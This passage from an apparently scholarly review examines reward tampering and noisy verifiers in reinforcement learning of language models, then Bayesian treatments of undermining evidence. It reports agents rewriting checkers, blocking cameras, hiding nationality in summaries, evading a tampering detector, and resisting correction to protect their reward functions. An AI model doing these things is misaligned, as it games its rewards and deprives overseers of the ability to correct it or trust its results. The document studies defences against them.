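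If the checker's errors are persistent, the same calculation gives a badly wrong answer. A fixed set of tests returns the same verdict on every run, so the same 55% of the work passes whether the tests are run once, twice or three times. The calculation's only solution is then a perfect checker, however bad the tests are. Zhang finds this kind of error in tests that developers use in practice, which accept the same wrong program each time it appears. Three different checkers can replace the three runs, but only if their errors are independent given the work's true quality. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language-model judges made such similar errors that they were worth about two independent votes.

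Patrini and colleagues estimated the noise matrix from anchor points, examples that almost certainly belong to a known class. If a designer is sure that a set of patches is good, the share that the checker rejects estimates its false-negative rate. But the anchors must resemble the rest of the work. Blank files are certainly bad, but a checker that rejects every blank file may still accept many plausible-looking mistakes.

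### How much correction has helped language models

GRPO cancels the correction because it standardises the rewards within each group. If two of four answers pass, the corrected rewards are 1.143, 1.143, −0.286 and −0.286. Their average is 0.429 and their standard deviation is 0.714, so GRPO turns them into +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same values it would produce from the raw verdicts. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that this standardisation cancels any correction that only rescales the reward and shifts it by a constant.

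They solve this by dividing by an estimate of the standard deviation that the *true* rewards would have had. To get the estimate, they take the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part that the checker's errors added. When half of the answers are good, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.505. The honest checker's errors added 0.255 of that, so the true variance is 0.25. This correction matters most for hard questions. By their formula, the honest checker's errors shrink the average GRPO update to 70% of its proper size when half of the answers are good, but to 47% when only one in ten is.

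They tested this with the error rates used here, 0.2 and 0.1, by flipping correct rewards at random while training a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on school mathematics:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No noise | 78.38% |
| Noise, no correction | 75.73% |
| Noise, corrected reward, ordinary standard deviation | 75.44% |
| Noise, corrected reward and corrected standard deviation | 77.88% |

The full correction recovered most of the loss, while correcting the reward alone did not help, as expected from the algebra. When the two real reward models replaced the artificial noise, the full correction raised the same model's accuracy from 76.47% to 79.12% with one and from 72.37% to 75.18% with the other.

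Another result makes these gains look less secure. With the first reward model, correcting the reward but keeping the ordinary standard deviation lowered accuracy from 76.47% to 72.82%. El Mansouri and colleagues take this to confirm that both parts of the correction are necessary. But by their proof, correcting only the reward produces the same updates as uncorrected training when the verdicts are the same, so the difference of 3.65 points presumably comes from chance or from some detail of the implementation. That difference is larger than the 2.65-point gain they attribute to the full correction.

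Most of their other experiments use Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting the average removes the constant in the correction, so the correction only divides every reward difference by J. With a J of 0.7, this makes the reward 1.43 times as strong relative to the penalty for drifting away from the original model. A designer could get the same balance by weakening the penalty. In one experiment, a small Llama model reached 59.84% with uncorrected noise, 65.69% with no noise and 71.04% with corrected noise. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization. A simpler possibility is that the original penalty was too strong for this model, and any change with the same effect would have helped.

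With real reward models, correcting Dr. GRPO improved mathematics results by about 2 to 6.7 points. In programming, where the reward model accepted 53% of bad code, accuracy rose from 9.01% to 10.50% for one model and from 8.55% to 8.68% for another. Gupta and Joshi add that these experiments left out clipping, a standard limit on the size of each policy change, and that restoring it in a short test raised the uncorrected result by about 6 points. El Mansouri and colleagues found that their correction still helped with clipping on.

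Cai and colleagues report that both of their corrections beat uncorrected training, and that the forward version learned faster and stayed stable under heavier noise. In Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results, the forward correction scored 31.2, against 20.4 without correction, when the checker wrongly rejected answers because of their format. The largest improvements came in tests where the experimenters had designed the noise. With real checkers, the forward correction beat an ordinary rule-based reward by 1.2 to 2.8 points. A correction may well be worth using for a gain of that size, since it takes little extra work once the designers have the error rates.

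### Wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested the forward correction on a different kind of error. They started with a published set of mathematics problems whose answer keys were supposedly wrong answers produced by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model they planned to train. They used GPT-5 Pro and manual checks to remove problems whose keys were actually right. This eliminated 16.4% of the set and left 12,769 problems.

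They then trained the model on data in which half of the keys were wrong. To see the best that the forward correction could do, they gave it the true noise rates. The forward correction and four other algorithms intended to make training more stable did about as well as uncorrected GRPO. All five finished 3.1 to 7.3 points behind ordinary GRPO with clean data.

The forward correction did no better on errors made by people. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 372, or 62%. One author proposed each repair and a second checked it. Models trained on the original examples with the forward correction were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than models trained on the repaired ones, and one large model did worse with the correction than without it.

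Knowing the true rates did not help because the noise was not class-conditional. On a question with a wrong key, for example, a model might give the right answer 30% of the time, the key's wrong answer 40%, and other wrong answers 30%. The checker rejects every right answer, so its false-negative rate is 100%. It accepts 40 of every 70 wrong answers, so its false-positive rate is 57% and J is −0.57. On a question with a correct key, J is 1. A correction that uses one average for the whole dataset multiplies the updates on both questions by the same positive number, so the updates on the first question still point the wrong way.

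Even knowing the exact error rates for that question would not be enough. The corrected rewards would be −0.75 for a pass and +1 for a fail, which average 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. But wrong answers that don't match the key would also receive +1, the same as the right answer. Anyone who knew the rates for each question this precisely would know which keys were wrong and could correct the keys instead. Gupta and Joshi found that re-verifying the labels was the only remedy in the literature for wrong answer keys.

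Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes are especially damaging because the model readily produces those answers. When trained only on wrong answer keys, Zhu and Kang's model earned an average reward 149% higher than on clean data, and its answers became less varied. They call this a confirmation bias loop, in which the model is rewarded for errors it already favours and stops looking for alternatives. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* similarly distinguishes active wrong labels, which the model does produce, from inactive ones, which it never produces and so is never rewarded for matching. A noise matrix assigns both the same rate. Early stopping also does not protect against wrong labels that follow a pattern, since the network can learn that pattern as early as the correct one.

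Preference labels have the same weakness. If a reviewer comparing two answers picks the worse one by accident at a fixed rate $\varepsilon$, the chance that the record favours answer A is $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$, where $p$ is the chance that a careful reviewer would favour it. A designer can build this into the loss as a forward correction. But if reviewers tend to choose the longer answer, the errors depend on the answers, and the model can learn to write longer ones. Gupta and Joshi cite work on preference-based reinforcement learning in which such errors badly degraded a leading noise-robust method in some settings, where a method with no explicit treatment of noise often did better.

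### What corrected training pays for tampering

Suppose the coding agent rewrites the honest checker so that everything passes, then submits worthless work. If the designers keep using the error rates they measured beforehand, each pass gives the agent a reward of 1.143. An agent that does every task well and leaves the checker alone averages only 1, because the checker still rejects a tenth of its work. Without the correction, the average reward would be 1 for tampering and 0.9 for honest good work. The correction divides every difference in reward by J, so it increases the advantage of tampering from 0.1 to 0.143. For the checker with error rates of 0.4 and 0.5, the average corrected reward would be 6 for tampering and 1 for honest good work.

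Once the agent has altered the checker, the false-positive rate is 100% and the false-negative rate is zero. J is then 0, and the formula for the corrected reward has no solution. The verdict is always the same, so no reward that depends only on it could separate good work from bad.

Measuring the rates again during training can make the problem worse. If the agent tampers with the checker for half of its bad work and never for its good work, the false-positive rate over all bad work rises to 60% and J falls to 0.3. The corrected reward is then 1.333 for a pass and −2 for a fail. Bad work still averages 0, as the designers intended, but it averages 1.333 with tampering and −1.333 without. Honest good work still averages 1, so updating the rates, even accurately, has raised the advantage of tampering over honest good work from 0.143 to 0.333. To remove that advantage, the designers would need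 separate rates for altered and unaltered checkers, and evidence other than the verdict to identify which kind produced each pass.

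## The view that the learner's influence over its feedback must be removed

With uncorrected rewards, the coding agent averages at most 0.9 per step if it works honestly, but it gets 1 every time if it interferes with the checker. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that if it can always interfere, its best policy is to do so at every step. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that the agent gives to a reward one step later. Constant tampering is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is the most that any policy can earn. One step of honest work followed by the best possible behaviour is worth at most 0.9 + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

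$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(0.9 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 0.1$$

No credence appears in this calculation, so on this view designers have to change what the agent pursues or what its actions can affect.

Africa and Ting also trained two small language models to grade their own answers. In one condition the model's grade was its reward, and in another an outside measure of quality set the reward and the grade had no effect. On one-sentence news summaries, Llama-3.1-8B earned a reward of about 0.95 when its own grade was the reward, but the measured quality of its summaries was about 0.05. When the outside measure set the reward, the quality was about 0.20. The models still overrated their summaries by about 0.55 in that condition, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward.

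### Tracing the paths from action to reward

A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a farmer's sprinkler. The season affects both the rain and how long the sprinkler runs, which both affect how slippery the pavement is. A passer-by who sees the sprinkler running learns something about the season. Someone who turns it on by hand does not, because the season no longer controls it. Turning it on still makes the pavement slippery, though. An action can affect a variable only if a chain of arrows leads from the action to that variable.

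*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that also mark the agent's decisions and the rewards it maximizes. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its reward. Influencing a variable can therefore be an instrumental goal only if the variable lies on a path from a decision to a reward. If no such path exists, tampering with the variable cannot raise the agent's reward, however capable the agent is. A path doesn't guarantee that tampering would help the agent, because the influence along it may have no effect on the reward or may lower it.

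The coding agent's designers want it to earn reward through the path *action → program → reward*. Tampering uses other paths:

| What the agent influences | Path | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function | action → reward function → reward | An agent alters the program that computes its score |
| The feedback that trains the reward function | action → feedback → reward function → reward | A personal assistant makes its user easier to please |
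| The inputs to the reward function | action → sensor → reading → reward | A car exploits a fault that makes it appear to have arrived |

The assistant is the main example in *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), and the car example comes from Everitt and colleagues. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) point out in *Alignment Tampering* that influence over the feedback is hard to avoid when a language model is trained on human preferences, because people usually compare answers that the model itself wrote.

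Everitt and colleagues do not count it as tampering when an agent exploits a mistake in a reward function without changing the function. For example, an incomplete code fix may pass because the tests are too narrow. The agent then receives its reward through the intended path, so blocking the other paths will not prevent this kind of exploit.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

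In Everitt and colleagues' main example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. One setting determines whether each rock in the area earns +1 or −1, and another does the same for diamonds. The agent can flip either setting by standing on a particular tile. The user wants diamonds, but the settings initially reward rocks and penalize diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the settings. An ordinary reinforcement learner sets both to +1 and pushes all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

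Write $S_t$ for the state of the world at time *t* and $\theta_t$ for the settings at that time. The ordinary agent chooses its actions at time *k* to maximize the first sum below. The first design principle replaces it with the second:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\theta_t) \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\theta_k)$$

The agent now scores every predicted future with the reward function settings it has when it chooses, which it can no longer influence. This removes the path *action → later reward function → reward*. If a coding agent of this kind considered rewriting its checker, it would score the resulting program with its *present* checker, which would still report the bug.

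The agent's later actions, however, will follow the later settings, and the designer has to decide whether the agent takes this into account when it plans. If it does, a longer path remains:

*action → later reward function → later action → later state → reward by present standards*

The agent then has a reason to preserve its reward function, so that its later actions serve its present goal. In the example, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. It resists the correction its designers intended, even though it has no incentive to tamper for a higher score.

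The alternative is an agent that plans as if its present settings would govern all its later actions. Under that assumption, changing the settings wouldn't affect the reward it is maximizing, so it neither avoids the user nor stands on the tiles. It passes the user in the normal course of its work, receives the correction and gathers diamonds. However, it won't protect its reward function from accidents either. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) had already found that agents that ignore the effects of modification risk damaging themselves, while agents that foresee those effects resist modification.

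Everitt and colleagues' proof that the second agent has no reason to influence its reward function makes two assumptions. The first is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other people can inspect it, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The second is that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on the reward function's later settings. For the agent that does foresee changes, proving that it will only try to preserve its reward function requires a third assumption, that the settings carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might alter them just to learn something from the user's reaction.

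### Pursuing a reward that the agent cannot change

Under a second principle, the true reward is a hidden fact, like the true quality of a piece of work, and what the user says or does is evidence about it. The agent maximizes its expected true reward given that evidence. It interprets its feedback much as an orthodox Bayesian would, but it has a different goal, because a high reading is no longer valuable in itself.

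User feedback now reaches the reward only by changing what the agent does:

*action → feedback → later action → later state → true reward*

On such a path, the only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative, because false feedback would lead the agent to pursue the wrong thing by its own standards. In the grid example, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user at once, learns that diamonds are the goal and collects them. The proof needs the same kinds of assumptions as before, applied to the feedback.

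Wanting better information can also have bad effects; Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. A more basic difficulty is that the true reward never appears in the agent's data, so the agent cannot learn from experience how feedback relates to it, and the designer has to specify the relationship. Designers often assume that users act more or less rationally in pursuit of what they want, but this assumption doesn't cover feedback that the agent has corrupted. If the designer gets the relationship wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

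Another version avoids this by having the agent pursue what the user would have taught it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. In the grid, that policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user behaves can predict that the user would then have set the reward to favour diamonds, so it pursues diamonds whatever the current settings are. Its actual actions can't change what would have happened under the fixed policy. But it may also ignore a correction that the user makes only because of something it actually did, and such corrections are often the important ones.

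In both versions, the agent cannot expect to shift what it will learn in a direction it prefers. This condition is close to the principle of reflection, and a later section examines whether coherent beliefs alone could guarantee it.

### Rewarding beliefs instead of readings

Neither principle protects the inputs to a reward function. In another grid, the agent sees only a few nearby tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its view of the goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its view, which Everitt and colleagues compare to taping pictures to a camera lens. The agent then gets reward for diamonds that aren't there, even if its reward function hasn't been altered.

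The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has put a picture over its lens can remember doing so, and it needs to know where the real diamonds are to predict what it will see once the picture is gone. Its belief about the diamonds therefore stays the same, and so does its reward. The path *action → sensor → reading → reward* now passes through a belief that takes into account how the reading was produced.

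The designers must be able to tell from the agent's internal state what it believes. Experiments by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues on detecting tampered measurements show that this is difficult even when the network is not trying to hide anything. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether it has done the task, because otherwise it has no reason to keep track of this.

Further training can change how the agent represents its beliefs. A pair of numbers such as (0.9, 0.1) might mean "probably a diamond" today and "probably a rock" after an update, so a fixed reward function meant to reward diamonds would start to reward rocks. The designer then faces the earlier choice again: an agent that foresees such changes may resist further training of its model of the world, while one that ignores them will not protect that model from damage.

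### Asking about an action other than the one taken

These principles describe ideal agents that plan with explicit models. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) looked for a method that works with ordinary training algorithms. A supervisor gives actions approval scores based on how good their long-term consequences are likely to be, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest score at each step. This alone does not prevent tampering, because an action may corrupt the supervisor's score for that same action.

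Suppose honest work deserves an approval of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever answer arrives at that step:

| | Answer about honest work | Answer about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works honestly | 1 | 0 |
| The agent tampers | 11 | 10 |

Suppose the correct rating is 1 for honest work and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to any rating given. An ordinary learner gets a rating only for the action it took, so it receives 1 for honest work and 10 for tampering, and learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and gets a rating for the other. If it chooses each action half the time, the ratings average 6 for honest work and 5 for tampering. More frequent tampering would raise both averages by the same amount, so honest work always averages one point more.

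Uesato and colleagues prove this in general for policy gradients, a family of training algorithms. Let *k* be the action that the agent asks about, δ(*k*) the approval it deserves and *c* the corruption. The gradient ∇log π(*k*) is the direction in which the policy's parameters must move to make *k* more likely. The average update is

$$E[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)] = E[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)] + E[c]\;E[\nabla\log\pi(k)]$$

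The last term splits into two factors because *c* depends on the action taken, which the agent drew independently of *k*. The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1, so the pushes towards them cancel on average. This leaves the update the agent would have received without corruption.

The proof assumes that tampering shifts every answer by the same amount. Suppose instead that it adds 10 only to answers about tampering. If the agent tampers with probability *p*, those answers average 10*p*, while answers about honest work stay at 1. Training then favours honest work only if *p* is below 0.1. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their guarantee might extend to such cases if the agent rarely chooses these self-promoting actions, but they do not prove it.

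A coding agent that makes its checker pass everything also breaks the assumption. If the change lasts for one step, the checker's answers average 1 for honest work and *p* for tampering, so honest work still scores higher, by a margin that shrinks as tampering becomes more common. If the change is permanent, every later answer is the same and the agent can learn nothing more from the checker. A theorem in a later section gives the conditions under which feedback from other sources is enough to recover the truth.

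### The REALab experiments

Researchers could not test any of this in the usual simulators, because those deliver rewards through a channel that no action can affect. Kumar and colleagues built REALab so that feedback would be part of the simulated world. The distance between two blocks represents each feedback value, so an agent that moves a block changes the feedback it reads.

In Uesato and colleagues' main test, agents gathered small apples worth 1 point and could open a door to reach a large one worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback that an agent read ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. These were the results after training:

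| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
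| Ordinary learning from secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% presumably reflects accidents. The best decoupled agent did no worse. But much of the improvement came from approval alone. The agents trained on approval of their own actions tampered when they came across the blocks, but did not seek them out.

The detector's failure is a warning to designers who would rather punish tampering than remove what the agent gains from it. The detector caught all the tampering by an ordinary agent it had not seen before. But an agent trained against the detector found ways to tamper undetected, and did so in 46% of episodes.

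These experiments show that the method can work with neural networks, but they used an unrealistically good supervisor, a network that had already learned the task from secure rewards. Designers who had such rewards could train on them directly.

### Removing the incentive to prepare later tampering

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies part of this idea to language models. Its method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", rewards the agent at each step only for that step's immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Ordinary training also credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to weaken a check now to get more reward later.

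MONA removes the paths in a causal diagram from an action to all later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the overseer's present judgement, for example by making a bad action look promising. MONA therefore protects against schemes that need several steps, whereas decoupled approval is meant to protect the overseer's answer within a single step.

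Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. An evaluator scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests and poor code that passed them. Training with MONA produced a lower observed reward, but the code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

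In the second, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The data were artificial, and nationality always predicted the "correct" decision. Models with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through the summary without naming it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, these models' scores fell sharply. The MONA models' scores did not change, which shows that nationality had not affected their decisions.

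The third was a small grid called Camera Dropbox, in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole but can score twice if it blocks a camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original project's released data, that a neural network with ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and an ideal overseer, it blocked the camera in 0.0% and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

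The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In a further loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish each task and used the copy's result as the approval. The trained model again learned to slip nationality into the summary, this time to influence the frozen copy. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on how it turns out.

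### What the protection costs

One objection is that an overseer who must approve actions in advance will hold the agent back, and Farquhar and colleagues accept much of this. Their example is a move that the program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts thought was a mistake until it proved brilliant. MONA would probably not have learned the move, because no overseer would have seen its value. In January 2025, they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for systems at the time and recommended closer monitoring first.

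In Go, though, the observed reward is the true reward, so the feedback doesn't need protecting. The drawback of removing the learner's influence is harder to assess when the two rewards can differ. In the programming experiment, training with MONA led to lower observed reward but better true performance. Ordinary training is probably the better choice when the checker is complete and secure. If the agent can weaken the checker, the designer may lose nothing of value by accepting less observed reward.

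The need for a competent overseer is a more serious problem. Decoupled approval makes the overseer's job harder, because it requires judging actions that the agent never took. Farquhar and colleagues reply that judging a plan is easier than devising one, and they found in Camera Dropbox that even quite noisy approval could produce good behaviour if the agent optimized over a somewhat longer horizon. Heath replaced the ideal overseer with simple learned classifiers. In the best run, the agent showed no tampering but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence in either direction, because Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original work, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to tamper.

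Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, remove the need for an overseer by returning to the idea of judging the future by present standards. When an agent has a new experience with a surprising reward, their method simulates further training with and without that experience. It scores both resulting policies with the agent's current estimate of reward, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. Across four grid tasks, including rocks and diamonds, and three simulated robots, the method performed about as well as training on the true reward. On the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

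The method needs a starting set of experiences that contain no tampering or other exploitation of the reward. Without one, it did no better than the ordinary learner. Much of its success may come from that set, because a reward model trained on the set and then frozen matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In a task where the agent could corrupt its own view of the world, the method worked only when the researchers supplied an accurate model of what was really there, so it did not solve the problem that Hibbard's proposal addresses. If the agent's first estimate of reward is wrong, the method may also reject the experiences that would correct that estimate, much as the agent on the grid avoided the user and went on gathering rocks.

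## Whether later evidence can discredit a channel

Protecting a channel doesn't help an agent that has already learned from a faulty one. Suppose a pass raised the coding agent's credence that its work is good from 0.5 to 0.8. If the agent later learns that someone had altered the checker to pass everything, its credence should return to 0.5.

Philosophers call such news undermining evidence because it weakens the support a source gave without bearing directly on what the source reported. By contrast, a maintainer's report that the program crashes is direct evidence that the work is bad, and it could lower the credence to well below 0.5.

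### Why a Jeffrey shift blocks the correction

Before the check, the agent regards tampering as equally likely whether its work is good or bad. A Jeffrey shift changes the probability of good work, but rigidity keeps every probability conditional on good work, or on bad work, as it was:

$$q(\text{tampered} \mid \text{good}) = p(\text{tampered} \mid \text{good}) = p(\text{tampered})$$

$$q(\text{tampered} \mid \text{bad}) = p(\text{tampered} \mid \text{bad}) = p(\text{tampered})$$

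Tampering still has the same probability in both cases, so the two propositions remain independent after the shift. It follows that

$$q(\text{good} \mid \text{tampered}) = q(\text{good}) = 0.8$$

and the news has no effect. If the agent starts with a 10% credence in tampering, its credences change like this:

| | Before the pass | After a Jeffrey shift to 0.8 | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
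| Good work, intact checker | 45% | 72% | 75% |
| Good work, altered checker | 5% | 8% | 5% |
| Bad work, intact checker | 45% | 18% | 15% |
| Bad work, altered checker | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Credence in good work, given an altered checker | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The shift multiplied the odds of good work by 4 whether the checker was altered or intact, and it does the same when the propositions are not independent. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that an altered checker examines 18% of the bad work and 2% of the good work. News of tampering should then lower the credence that the work is good to 0.1, but after the shift the news lowers it only to about 0.31.

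### Weisberg's dilemma

In *Commutativity or Holism?* (2009), Weisberg gives this proof and argues that it shows a conflict between two attractive principles, commutativity and confirmational holism. Commutativity requires the agent to reach the same credence whether it hears about the tampering before or after it sees the pass. Confirmational holism is the view that how strongly an experience supports a claim always depends on background beliefs. For example, an agent that already knows someone altered the checker should ignore a pass.

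An agent that makes Jeffrey shifts can respect holism by choosing its input in the light of what it already believes, but then the order matters. A fixed factor removes the effect of order and gets both cases wrong:

| | Pass, then news of tampering | News of tampering, then pass |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey shift, input chosen by judgement | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Fixed factor of 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Right answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |

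Christensen had already raised the problem of holism in *Confirmational Holism and Bayesian Epistemology* (1992). As Weisberg explains, Christensen objected that the only background belief affecting the result with Field's number is the prior in the claim itself. Christensen left open whether a more sophisticated rule could do better. Weisberg uses Wagner's theorem to argue that no rule can, as long as the agent makes rigid shifts on the same propositions in both orders. Suppose a glimpse of a jellybean raises your credence that it is red from 1/10 to 9/10, a Bayes factor of 81. For the order of evidence not to matter, the glimpse must also have a factor of 81 for someone who already knows that the lamps are tinted red.

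Weisberg accepts that the order of experiences can itself be evidence. The argument requires only that order should make no difference to the question at hand in some cases, such as those of the jellybean and the lamps.

Conditioning on the report solves the problem for this fault. If the agent's model of the checker includes a 10% chance of tampering, a pass raises its credence to 0.765, and learning of tampering returns it to 0.5. Weisberg replies that a holist can undermine the report too. Someone who retreats from "the jellybean is red" to "it looks red to me" may then learn from a neurology lab that she is a poor judge of her own colour experiences. Similarly, the coding agent may learn that someone edited its log, and then Jeffrey's objection that no report is quite certain applies again.

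### Including the state of the checker

Defenders of Jeffrey's rule reply that the agent gave it the wrong input. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, points out that if the input is only a shift in confidence between "good" and "bad", the agent has no new belief about why its confidence rose. For all it believes, the cause could be a checker, a rumour or a lapse of rationality, so news about a checker gives it no reason to change its mind. If Huber is right, 0.8 is the correct answer for an agent that kept the number but forgot its source.

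In *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, Miller (2016) shows how to include the missing information. In his example, a colleague claims, perhaps as a joke, to have slipped a parent a drug that distorts colours. The parent then comes home to a bicycle that looks green. Seeing it should make him more confident that it is green, but should also make that belief depend on whether he took the drug. Jeffrey had already proposed that when an experience affects several propositions, the cells should be all the combinations of their truth values. For the coding agent, these are the four combinations in the first table. If the agent gives them the probabilities in the last column, learning of tampering returns its credence to 0.5.

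Jeffrey's rule does not supply the probabilities for the cases in which the checker was altered. Suppose the agent settles on a credence of 0.8 in good work and 0.1 in tampering. It could then give the combination of good work and an altered checker any probability from 0 to 0.1. If it chooses 0.08, later learning that the checker was altered leaves its credence in good work at 0.8. If it chooses 0.05, that credence returns to 0.5, and if it chooses 0.02, it falls to 0.2. To choose 0.05, the agent must already understand how tampering affects the evidential value of a pass.

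Weisberg objects that an update rule is supposed to work this out. Miller answers that every form of conditioning has an input problem, since none can turn a raw experience into new credences. Miller reports that, in conversation, Weisberg draws the milder lesson that Bayesians need a more objective theory that lets agents update directly on perceptual states.

Miller's answer is a good defence of the consistency of Jeffrey's rule, but the designer still has to include the possible faults in the cells. Ten faults that can occur in any combination, together with the quality of the work, make 2,048 cells. The independence proof still applies to any fault the agent left out. If the agent considered that fault irrelevant to the cells when the pass arrived, learning about it later will not change their probabilities. Miller notes that rigidity also prevents an agent from becoming more confident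 when it learns that its source was unusually reliable.

### Evidence with conditions attached

Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence* (2014), offers a way to calculate the probabilities of the cells. In Gallow's example, Sabeen sees what looks like a red cube. If the lighting is normal, her evidence is that the cube is red. If a trick lamp is on, she has no evidence about its colour. She conditions separately on each theory and its evidence, then averages the results, using her credences in the theories as weights:

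$$q(H) = \sum_i p(H \mid t_i, e_i)\,p(t_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the evidence Sabeen has if theory $t_i$ is true. She starts with a credence of 0.9 that the lighting is normal and 0.5 that the cube is red. Her credence that the cube is red rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95. If she then notices a trick lamp, that credence returns to 0.5.

A pass should raise the coding agent's credence from 0.5 to 0.818 if the checker is intact, and leave it at 0.5 if the checker has been altered. The agent gives these cases probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so after a pass its credence is 0.9 × 0.818 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.786. If it later learns that the checker was tampered with, it returns to 0.5.

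Gallow shows why an agent shouldn't simply condition on the statement "if the checker is intact, the work is good" after a pass, even if an intact checker never makes mistakes. The statement rules out only the case where the checker is intact and the work is bad, so conditioning on it lowers the agent's credence that the checker is intact from 9/10 to 9/11. Conditioning on the corresponding statement after a fail lowers it by the same amount. A bookmaker could therefore charge the agent $99 before the check for a bet that pays $110 if the checker is intact, then buy it back for $90 afterwards, whatever the verdict.

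Huber and *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* point out that Gallow's rule is a Jeffrey shift on a finer partition. The rule is still just as useful, because the designer's problem was choosing the input to such a shift. A more serious difficulty, which Gallow also discusses, is that the rule never changes the agent's credence in the background theories. An altered checker passes everything, so a pass should raise the agent's credence that the checker was tampered with, but the rule leaves that credence unchanged.

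Gallow therefore adds a term that moves credence between theories according to how well each predicted the evidence they agree on. If "the checker returned a pass" is evidence under both theories, the agent's credence in tampering rises from 0.1 to 0.168 and its credence in good work becomes 0.765. Conditioning on the report would give the same figures.

The order of experiences can still matter if the agent applies Gallow's rule to them one at a time. Gallow proposes that the agent keep its original credences and all its evidence, then recalculate from those credences using the combined evidence.

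### Giving up rigidity

Conditioning on a claim preserves the relative probabilities of the different ways it could be true. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues that this is often a mistake, because how you learn something can be a clue to how it is true. Suppose Al and Betty each toss a coin, and you learn that at least one coin landed heads. If you learn this from an announcement that rules out two tails, the probability of two heads is 1/3, as conditioning requires. If you see one of the coins land heads, without knowing whose it is, the other still has an even chance of heads, so the probability of two heads is 1/2.

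Yablo's alternative, "active conditioning", gives probabilities to what the learning event showed. If $S_1, S_2, \dots$ are the possibilities, then

$$q(H) = \sum_i q(S_i)\,p(H \mid S_i)$$

You were equally likely to have seen Al's coin or Betty's, and in either case the probability of two heads is 1/2, so the average is also 1/2.

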